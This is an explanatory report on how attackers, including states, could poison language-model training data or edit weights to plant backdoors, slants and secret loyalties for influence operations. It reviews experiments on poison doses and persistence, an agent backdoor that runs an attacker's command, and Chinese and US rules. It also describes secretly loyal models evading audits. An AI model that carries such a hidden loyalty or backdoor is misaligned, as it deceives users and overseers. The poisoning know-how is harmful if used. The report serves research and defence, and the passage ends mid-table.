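# Manipulating what a language model learns, and its use in influence operations

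## Features, associations and the stages at which a model can be altered

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using very large collections of text. Someone who can change that text or the weights can change what the model tells people about a person, a country or an event, and the change can spread to anything other companies and agencies have built on the model. Language models could therefore be used in influence operations, which are coordinated, often covert efforts to shape what a population believes or does. Governments have long run such operations through the press, broadcasting and social media, and some analysts expect them to manipulate training data as well.

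### How training turns text into weights

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure looks up the token that did follow and computes a penalty, the loss:

L = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. If p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if p was 0.05, it is about 3. The procedure then moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

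new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss would rise if the weight w grew, and η sets the size of the step. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

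Training adjusts a model's weights in the same way whether a sentence is true or false. If a town's name often comes shortly before words like "swindle" in the training text, the adjustments make such words more probable after the name. The model has then learned an association, which is a link between two things, here a name and a judgement.

A model's weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer. Engineers call these numbers activations, and unlike the weights they change with every input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a concept and affects later computation. Often the pattern is a direction. If the list of activations is treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, the concept is present to the extent that the arrow points in that direction. Researchers call this the linear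 representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a direction has its meaning only because training made the model use it for prediction. Features stored as directions are also easy for the next layer to use. A typical layer begins with a weighted sum of its inputs, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) explains that a weighted sum is all the layer needs to use such a feature.

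Place names can have their own features. In 2024 Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* described a combination of neurons in one of the company's models that activates at a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) showed that later steps in a model's computation use such features. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Texas were active as the model worked out this answer. When they suppressed those features and switched on features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

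The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their own notion of a feature fuzzy. Some concepts also can't be represented along a single line. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which refusal and truthfulness each take up several dimensions.

### An invented example

Take a fictional town, Ellerholt, and a model so small that one of its layers has three activations. Training has given the model an "untrustworthy" direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). When the name Ellerholt comes in, the layer produces h = (1.0, −0.5, 2.0). The third number carries the information that Ellerholt is a town. To find how strongly the name activates "untrustworthy", multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up:

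s = 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0 × 2.0 = 0.2

Suppose someone has tampered with the training text or the weights, and the same name now produces (1.6, 0.3, 2.0). The score becomes 0.96 + 0.24 = 1.2. The third number is unchanged, so the model still handles Ellerholt correctly as a town, and a geography quiz would not reveal the tampering.

Three firms have built products on this model, and each product uses s differently. The two that choose between wordings convert a raw value v into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−v).

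| Product | What it computes from s | Before (s = 0.2) | After (s = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summariser | Chance of writing that a resident "claimed" rather than "said" something, with v = 1.5s − 2 | 15% | 45% |
| Chatbot | Chance of adding a warning when a user asks about a shop in Ellerholt, with v = 2s − 3 | 7% | 35% |
| Hiring tool | Score for one applicant from Ellerholt, 72 − 5s; a score of 70 earns an interview | 71 | 66 |

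The applicant loses the interview even though nobody at the hiring firm wrote a rule about Ellerholt. The change in the summariser's choice of verb is the hardest to notice, because both verbs are acceptable English and only a count over many articles would reveal it.

Real models are messier than this. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) looked for a representation of trustworthiness in three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download, alter and republish), using 1,400 reader-rated personal accounts of purchases. Simple classifiers trained on the activations separated high-trust from low-trust accounts with a best accuracy of 62% to 67%, depending on the model. So the models contain a weak, partly linear signal of how trustworthy a piece of writing seems. Experiments would be needed to show whether a place name can be pushed along such a direction, and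 whether the change would carry over to products built on the model.

### Who can reach each stage

**Data collection** is the stage open to the most people, because developers take much of their text from the public web. But publishing a page does not guarantee that it will enter a model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the odds of getting text into that data for an outsider who has no access to a developer's data, code or weights and can only post comments on other people's web pages. The calculation multiplies three probabilities: that a page has a comment section, that the comment survives when software extracts plain text from the page, and that the page then passes the filters for language and quality.

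0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers simulated the rest on stored copies to avoid touching live sites. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters they used. The 0.13% is best read as an upper limit, since it assumes an attempt on every page that has comments. It also comes from testing one published set of filters, and the leading companies mostly keep theirs private. Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements, which failed completely because the crawler never saved their text.

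**Pretraining.** The people with access are the developer's own staff and anyone who has recruited them or stolen their credentials. They choose the mixture of data, write the filters and run the training code. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy study of tampering with advanced models, describes outsiders' attempts at this stage as "spray and pray" because they cannot know whether their text will survive or have the effect they want. An insider can read the filters first. Outsiders sometimes succeed. The study reports that in 2025 a single security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, put text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and gave users a way around its safety rules.

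**Post-training.** A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, just continues text. Post-training uses example answers and ratings of the model's output to turn it into an assistant or an agent. Accounts seem to differ on how closed this stage is to outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne hold that an attacker mostly needs inside access, because most of the data comes from private sources. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes organisations that typically collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source contributors, whose submissions are hard to vet. Both accounts are probably right about different developers. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that outsiders can influence training when companies learn from users' ratings, because that data comes from the public. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites the early case of Tay,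 a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and that Microsoft withdrew in less than a day.

When an attacker inserts text at one stage of training, its effect must survive the next stage. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) points out that material planted among example answers may lose its effect when the developer then trains the model on human preferences.

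Once a developer publishes the weights, anybody can change them and post the result under a similar name. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, only an insider or an intruder can change them directly, although some companies let customers pay to adjust a private copy. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights as a lower priority because they leave clear traces, such as visible zeros where weights have been erased or a jump in the loss when random noise is added. Both examples damage the whole model, though. A change confined to one association need not affect the overall loss much, so it may not leave such clear traces. Banerjee and Aarne worry more that somebody will replace the entire file with a separately trained version. They recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from the weights that no longer match if anyone has altered the file.

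**Reuse by others.** A downstream system is anything built on a model, such as a version with further training (fine-tuning), a smaller model trained to imitate its answers (distillation), a search assistant or a coding agent. Whoever builds one fully controls the new system but usually knows little about how the original was made. Models and datasets are shared on a large scale. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) counted more than 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and over 250 million downloads of its top four models in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*.

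### Methods of tampering and their results

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour. Weight editing means changing the model's parameters directly to alter one fact or behaviour, without the developer having to train on anything. The two methods require different access. A poisoner needs no connection to the developer, while an editor must have a copy of the weights and then get other people to use the edited copy. Definitions of "model poisoning" vary. Fendley and colleagues use the term when the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model, while NIST uses it for any poisoning that works through control of the parameters.

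Either method might in principle produce a backdoor, a slant or a hidden loyalty. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, which may be a string of characters, a subject or a situation. A backdoored model would speak fairly of Ellerholt until a question contained the trigger. A slant is a consistent tilt for or against a subject, so a model slanted against Ellerholt would disparage the town whenever it came up. Banerjee and Aarne consider slant the least worrying of the three because evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. That is a fair argument for major topics, but it is less convincing for a subject like Ellerholt, which evaluators might not think to ask about.

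A hidden loyalty, which most of the literature calls a secret loyalty, is an undisclosed and deliberately trained tendency to advance the interests of one actor, called the principal. If the principal were the council of a rival town, the model might disparage Ellerholt, praise the rival's schools or steer an investor there, depending on the conversation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from 2026, defines the term by the interests served and the lack of disclosure. A companion summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the tendency on purpose. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called this an unintended by-product of the model's knowledge of where it came from. If so, the behaviour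 resembled a hidden loyalty but was not one, because nobody had caused it on purpose.

These categories overlap. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* sorts loyalties by the range of conditions that activate them and the range of actions that may follow. A loyalty that is narrow in both respects, with one password leading to one fixed output, is also a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for the principal without any trigger. They judged that models at the time could not do this but might be able to in the near future.

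### Measuring a planted behaviour

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. Adapted slightly from the notation of Fendley and colleagues, it is

ASR = (1/N) × Σ F(M(T(x)))

Here x runs over N test inputs, T adds the trigger, M gives the model's answer, and F scores that answer as 1 if the planted behaviour appears and 0 if it doesn't. F can also take values between 0 and 1, for instance to grade how hostile an answer is.

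The figure means little without its companion, the rate of the same behaviour on K clean inputs z, which contain no trigger:

Clean rate = (1/K) × Σ F(M(z))

Suppose a model disparages Ellerholt in 180 of 200 answers to prompts that contain the trigger, and in 20 of 1,000 answers to prompts that don't. The attack success rate is 90% and the clean rate is 2%, so the backdoor is well hidden. If the clean rate were 85%, the trigger would have almost no effect, and the model would be slanted with or without it. Fendley and colleagues also define clean performance, which is easy to confuse with the clean rate. It measures how well the altered model does its ordinary work, such as translation or classification, and a drop might reveal the tampering.

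Since a slant has no trigger, the altered model should be compared with an unaltered one given the same questions. In the example above, the chatbot's 35% rate of warnings would look modest by itself, but it is five times the original 7%. All these rates describe what a model writes. They don't measure whether it changes readers' minds, which is what ultimately matters for an influence operation.

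### Weights, instructions and retrieval

A chatbot that tells a user to avoid the shops of Ellerholt may do so because of its weights, its system prompt or retrieved text. The system prompt is a block of text that the company running the chatbot normally puts ahead of everything the user types, and one line about Ellerholt there would be enough to produce the warning. In retrieval, software fetches web pages or documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model along with it, so a hostile article near the top of the search results could also produce the warning.

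NIST distinguishes between training data control, model control and resource control, which is control over documents that the system will fetch. The first two can change the model itself, while resource control leaves it unchanged. However, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can follow text in a fetched page as if it were an instruction.

The three answers look identical to the user, but the changes behind them differ in how long they last and how far they spread. A line in the system prompt affects only the product that uses it, and deleting the line ends the effect at once. A bad page stops affecting answers when the search no longer returns it. A change in the weights affects every product that uses those weights, and the operator cannot remove it by editing a prompt. "LLM grooming", the practice of publishing text in bulk so that language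 models absorb or retrieve it, covers both the training route and the search route, which is one reason reports of it can be hard to interpret.

Someone who has the weights can tell the cases apart by running the model with an empty system prompt and no retrieval, and checking whether it still gives the warning about Ellerholt. Someone testing a commercial chatbot from outside usually can't, because even if they can turn off web search, the company's hidden instructions stay in place. So a misleading answer from such a product does not by itself show that anybody tampered with its training.

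## Why analysts expect states to target training

Analysts who expect governments to tamper with training reason mostly from what a state would gain, which routes it could take and what might deter it. This reasoning can show that an operation would make sense, but not that one took place. None of the main analyses, from the first large study in 2023 to the Israeli and American ones of 2026, documents a state that changed a commercial model's answers by altering its training.

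### From writing propaganda to altering the model

Early work focused on a different danger, that propagandists would use language models to write their material cheaply. In October 2021, OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together 30 experts to discuss how language models might change influence operations. In the resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein and colleagues expected the models to draw more actors into propaganda and to help those who know little about their target's language or culture. They wrote that a propagandist needs a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the output and an audience open to the message.

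Someone who alters the training of a popular chatbot does not need their own network to distribute a message. The company that runs the chatbot delivers the message to people who ask it questions, although those people still have to believe the answer.

Shay Hershkovitz, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, makes the fullest case that this is a new kind of influence. Hershkovitz points out in *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) that poisoned data can affect a person who never sees the original text. Fake accounts and deepfakes, by contrast, work only if people look at them. Similar earlier tactics include ideological editing of Wikipedia and link farms built to manipulate search results. Both human analysts and AI systems now draw on Wikipedia, so a careful person who checks a chatbot's answer there may be checking it against the same bad text.

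The primer is weaker as a record of events. It presents four real-world cases: the Tay chatbot, manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites. Only the Pravda case involves a state. Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and other proxies close to governments, but the works cited for this are technical papers and surveys of possible attacks, and an article on big data and national security.

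Banerjee and Aarne judge states to be the most likely attackers because they have the motive, the money and a history of similar operations against industrial control systems. They are mostly concerned with sabotage. In their opening scenario, set in late 2028, Chinese operatives corrupt a coding agent so that American banks and agencies unknowingly install software with security holes. They rank political slant last among the ways to subvert a model. Their argument therefore supports a forecast of espionage and sabotage more than one of mass persuasion.

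### Four routes into a model

A state could publish text and hope that developers collect it, recruit an employee at a developer, get a whole company to cooperate, or release altered weights under a harmless name. The first two rows of the table draw on Hershkovitz and on Banerjee and Aarne, and the last two are mostly inferred from what each actor controls.

| Actor | Access | Cost | Precision | Risk of exposure |
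|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who publishes text | Public web only | Low per page, but filters force up the volume | Low; cannot choose which model absorbs the text or what it learns | Low for a few pages, rising with volume |
| Insider at a developer | Training data and filters, sometimes weights | High; recruitment takes time and may fail | High | Prosecution for the employee, diplomatic costs for the state |
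| Developer acting for a government | Everything | Small, since staff already train the model | Highest | Leaks by staff, tests by outsiders |
| Publisher of altered open weights | A copy of someone else's weights | Moderate, plus the work of attracting users | High; can test the model before release | The file stays open to inspection and comparison with the original |

Filters are the outsider's main expense, and a short calculation shows how they work on the budget. If a filter catches a share d of the planted text, then

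text to publish = text that must survive ÷ (1 − d)

In one experiment, 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of planted text would need 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume a very large model is trained on, so they conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let too much through.

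The same figures may be less encouraging for the attacker. At 99.9%, the attacker needs 250,000 documents instead of 250, and researchers can find that many pages repeating one message. The calculation also extrapolates from models of up to 13 billion parameters to one with 5 trillion. It concerns a simple backdoor and doesn't indicate how much text would change a model's answers about a country.

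Banerjee and Aarne rate the threat from insiders as moderately likely, because legitimate access makes it easier to succeed but the legal consequences deter some people. Espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. As far as they know, no court has tested whether the main American computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through authorised access.

However, someone with that much access may not need to poison the training data. The research group Forethought suspects that leading companies do not yet reliably stop a person from replacing a widely used model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. Its self-described rough note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), adds that such a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. If that is right, poisoning training data appeals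 most to the actors with the least access, who also have the least control over the result.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. A government might therefore need to win over only a few people to get a company's help. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leaders and state actors as the most worrying attackers. It forecasts that several states will have covert access inside the leading companies by the time AI systems automate AI research, but it offers no evidence about present infiltration.

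Someone who publishes altered weights controls the resulting model but can't be sure that anyone will use it. Hershkovitz estimates that a single poisoned release could compromise hundreds of downstream systems. For that to happen, developers would have to choose the altered copy over the original, which is usually just as easy to download.

### What a state would gain, and what it would pay

The most obvious attraction of targeting training is reach. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and a single model may serve many departments. A slant in that model could affect briefings that no foreign broadcaster could influence. But an outsider who plants text has little control over whether it enters several companies' models or none. The attacker's own citizens and allies may also use the affected model, and a slant on one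 subject reaches only people who ask about that subject or read something the model wrote on it.

The effect of planted text could also outlast its source, because deleting a web page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Hershkovitz adds that a manipulation could lie dormant until a crisis, which would let a state prepare it long in advance.

This method is slow. A crawler has to find the page, a developer has to select it for training, and the model then has to go through pretraining, post-training and release. A government that wants to influence an election next month can't use this route. Planting a behaviour that stays dormant until a crisis is harder still, because the behaviour has to survive every later round of training and be present in whichever model people are using when the crisis comes. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example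 of a year-long training run. If an attacker plants a loyalty in the ninth month, three months of ordinary training may remove it. Waiting until the end isn't dependable either, since companies keep training their models after release.

A state can also plausibly deny targeting training, because publishing a web page involves no break-in and the state can pay proxies to do it. Banerjee and Aarne think the fear of being identified, and of the sanctions or retaliation that could follow, is one of the few things holding states back. A large body of text that always favours one government does suggest who is behind it, but doesn't prove it.

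Obscurity also makes it hard for the attacker to measure results. A propagandist on social media can count views and shares. Someone who plants text for training can question the chatbot afterwards, but a changed answer might come from other news coverage, a web search or the company's hidden instructions. An outside auditor faces the same difficulty. A state could pay for such a campaign for years without finding out whether it had any effect.

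Training also hides the source. Readers can look up who owns a newspaper, but an answer from a model's weights blends many texts without citing them. This advantage shrinks when a chatbot searches the web and lists the pages it used. Hershkovitz says the clearest difference from ordinary influence operations is that the manipulation need not persuade the end user directly, because trusted systems summarise and recommend on the user's behalf. That seems right for automated decisions, such as a ranking that nobody reviews, but an answer about a foreign war still has to persuade the person reading it.

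The case that a state could target training is stronger than the case for doing so to shape opinion. The latter is more convincing if training is only a secondary aim. The same published text may have an effect through retrieval soon after a search engine indexes it, and may later enter training data at no extra cost. A state that already runs propaganda sites has little to lose by making them easy for crawlers to copy, even if it thinks the chance of changing a model is small.

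### Hidden loyalty as a separate threat

The concern about hidden loyalties grew out of work on seizures of power, above all Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*. Its starting point is that a model serving one principal becomes more valuable as people give AI systems more to do. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues for treating secretly loyal models as a separate problem. Critics, customers and regulators can respond to a loyalty that a developer writes into its public description of how a model should behave, but not to one they don't know about. The paper therefore concludes that secret loyalties need technical defences.

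Analysts disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Forethought thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. In January 2026, it thought that audits based only on a model's answers could probably detect such a loyalty. By May, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) had reported low detection rates for loyalties that researchers planted in test models.

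*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* says that the threat becomes catastrophic only if the model learns the loyalty the attacker intended, hides it from its overseers, and is both capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. Training might instil the wrong loyalty. In the essay's example, an attacker wants a model to favour North Korea's framing only in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would give the attack away. The author doubts that this will be much of an obstacle, since planted loyalties stayed within their intended bounds in two experiments.

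The same essay holds that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model picks up in training without anyone intending them. It argues that there are few plausible principals, so auditors could test a model for loyalty to each. The essay counts about 25 of high priority, mainly senior officials and company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 people if every insider with access to training is included. A single principal is also unlikely to get into every company, so models from different developers could check one another's work. If an attacker is discovered, a company can dismiss an employee and the courts can prosecute, although the essay concedes that a foreign intelligence service is harder to shut out.

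These arguments apply better to the insider than to the outsider. Developers all train on text from the public web, so planted text could give several models the same slant, and comparing their answers would not reveal it. The short list of principals also helps less when the planted behaviour is narrow, because an auditor looking for a slant in favour of a particular government still has to guess which border dispute or company it concerns.

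### Open demands on model content

Governments can also shape what models write by passing laws. A law may have the same effect on an answer as covert tampering, but people can read the law, argue about it and choose another product. Disclosure separates an open loyalty from a hidden one, but it is often partial. Users can learn from a published rule which way a model might lean, but not which pages the developer threw out or which answers changed as a result.

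China's rules on generative AI cover training as well as output. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. They must also take steps to make their training data more truthful, objective and diverse, which may be hard to reconcile with the political requirements. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. During inspections, providers must explain where their training data came from.

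Since 1 November 2025, a national standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), has set numerical limits for some of these duties. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also filter all training data, and at least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. To guard against covert control of their models, providers must regularly inspect them for backdoors. CSET's translators question how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

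The interim measures were still in use in 2026. Digital Policy Alert reported that 48 new services completed registration in January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026), and that the regulator announced another 72 in May. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. But a developer that trains one model to satisfy them and publishes its weights would pass the changes on to users abroad, who may not know about the rules.

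The American order is narrower and works through purchasing. President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Executive Order 14319, on 23 July. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach must pay for the system's removal.

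The emphasis on disclosure would count against a hidden loyalty too. But the order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma, so the government decides part of what counts as ideological. Banerjee and Aarne cite the order and want procurement rules that require neutrality, but they warn that assessments of neutrality easily become political and always involve some subjective judgement.

The order remains in force, and in autumn 2026 agencies were still working out how to apply it. In December 2025, the White House budget office sent all agencies a memo with instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules (GovExec, 2025). The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, then wrote a contract clause that became mandatory on 19 October. *‘Hallelujah’*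 (Will, 2026) reports that the final version drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the text, but that the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that this expression could mean very different things to different people.

A Pentagon memo of 20 October states that compliance is mandatory and supplies template contract language. Buyers must obtain enough information from a contractor to judge whether a model complies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The guidance acknowledges that buyers will usually get less information from contractors further removed from the original developer.

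## Poisoning experiments: how much text it takes and whether the effect lasts

Researchers test poisoning by training pairs of models, one with planted text in its data and one without, and comparing how they behave. Most of the evidence on pretraining comes from three studies published between 2024 and 2026. They show fairly convincingly that a small amount of text can teach a model a simple behaviour. The evidence that planted text can change the claims a finished chatbot makes is weaker.

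### What survived post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first test of whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data outlast post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot by training it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They counted an effect as persistent if the poisoned chatbots still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones.

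Three of the four planted behaviours persisted. The strongest was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish. After post-training, the trigger produced gibberish in up to 100% of answers, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. The researchers detected gibberish by its perplexity, which follows from the loss L defined earlier:

perplexity = e^(average L per token)

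An answer counted as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, meaning that a separate model gave the typical token a probability below 1%.

Another backdoor made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more this way than clean models did when given a handcrafted request. The belief test, described below, also had a lasting effect.

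The backdoor that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. In 2024 the researchers concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten it, but the final version of their paper (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) explains that the models never learned to comply reliably, even before safety training. Developers can therefore no longer treat the failed backdoor as evidence that post-training removes poison. To show that it does, researchers have to measure the behaviour both before and after post-training.

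The gibberish backdoor also persisted when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens. The researchers didn't test the other behaviours at lower doses, so this figure doesn't show how much text it takes to change a belief.

### Shifting a model's stated beliefs

The belief test is the closest of the four to an influence operation, because it used no trigger and so could affect anyone who asked about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For products they picked the favoured side at random, and for facts they always favoured the wrong answer. They kept back ten questions about each pair for testing. The attack succeeded on a question if

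p(favoured answer) > p(other answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each of two prepared answers.

After post-training, the poisoned models consistently favored the planted product or claim more often than clean models did. One chatbot with 7 billion parameters told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California, when it is much larger, and gave false areas for both states.

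This score records only which answer is ahead. If a model's preference for the favoured answer over the other rises from 49% to 51%, that counts as a success, but a rise from 10% to 45% doesn't. The score also doesn't show what a chatbot would write if it were free to answer that both brands make good printers.

Graf and colleagues repeated the test on smaller models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three of the product pairs. They measured the base models before and after training them on example answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned model preferred the planted brand than a clean model of the same size did.

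| Parameters | 0.1% planted, base model | 0.1% planted, after post-training | 0.001% planted, base model | 0.001% planted, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. Most people use post-trained assistants, so the smaller figures are the relevant ones. They are also uncertain, because the researchers used 20 test comparisons per pair, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. When the researchers planted text that looked more like ordinary writing, the largest model showed no lasting shift (−0.3 points).

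The largest base model kept more than half of its shift even when the planted text was cut to a hundredth of the original amount. Post-training protected that model far more than reducing the planted text did.

It isn't clear whether the same would hold for larger models. Zhang and colleagues found lasting shifts in models of up to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear pattern by model size. They also tested many more pairs. But the two studies used different data and post-training, so the difference in results could have several causes.

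### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data

Both of these studies set the dose as a share of the training data. If the effect depends on that share, large developers have some natural protection, because an attacker must plant more text as the training set grows. Banerjee and Aarne assume 100 trillion training tokens for a very large model. A 0.1% dose would then be 100 billion tokens, as much text as Zhang and colleagues used to train a whole model.

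Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that an attacker could reach 0.1%. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia when archivists copy it. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the open training collection they used, so such an attacker could control up to 0.27% of the data. The argument is much weaker for the newer Dolma 3 collection, where Wikipedia's share is only 0.067%, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. The comparison is rough, since the older figure counts tokens and the newer one counts documents, but an attacker would probably have to alter many sources besides Wikipedia to reach 0.1%.

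*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged the assumption that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in the data that were again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each model received about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so larger models received more. For the two smallest sizes, the researchers also tried half and double that amount.

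The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and the researchers considered a rise of 50 enough for success.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. (Banerjee and Aarne's calculation, quoted earlier, uses a lower figure of 287,000.) Their share of the data was very different in the smallest and largest models:

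600 million parameters: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents were enough. If the attack had needed a constant 0.0035% of the training tokens, it would have taken 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smaller one, but this made no noticeable difference to the attack.

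Souly and colleagues found similar results with other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed the training of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also used poisoned examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, a similar language switch during fine-tuning. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

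One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by extra clean data. Another, which the experiments didn't test directly, is that an artificial trigger almost never appears in clean text, so that text doesn't teach the model to continue the trigger differently.

The gibberish models never went through post-training, so this study can't show whether 250 documents would affect a finished chatbot. A side experiment on the language switch gives some reason to doubt that they would. The researchers trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in the open model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples lowered the rate to below 30%. However, these examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know about. Further pretraining on clean text also weakened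 the backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

### A backdoor that survived the making of an agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor across a full training pipeline. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% planted. They then turned the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer, using clean post-training on example answers, preference pairs and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks that software can check. When the trigger appeared, a successful backdoor made the agent issue one fixed command that would let an attacker run programs on the machine.

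The study's best-known figures are 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the three sizes. These figures count a request as a success if the command appeared at least once when the agent was given the request 32 times. The rate for a single attempt, given in the appendix, is much lower. The researchers trained each model three times, and the ranges show how much those runs differed.

| Parameters | At least one success in 32 | Range | Single attempt | Range |
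|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 0.0–1.7% |
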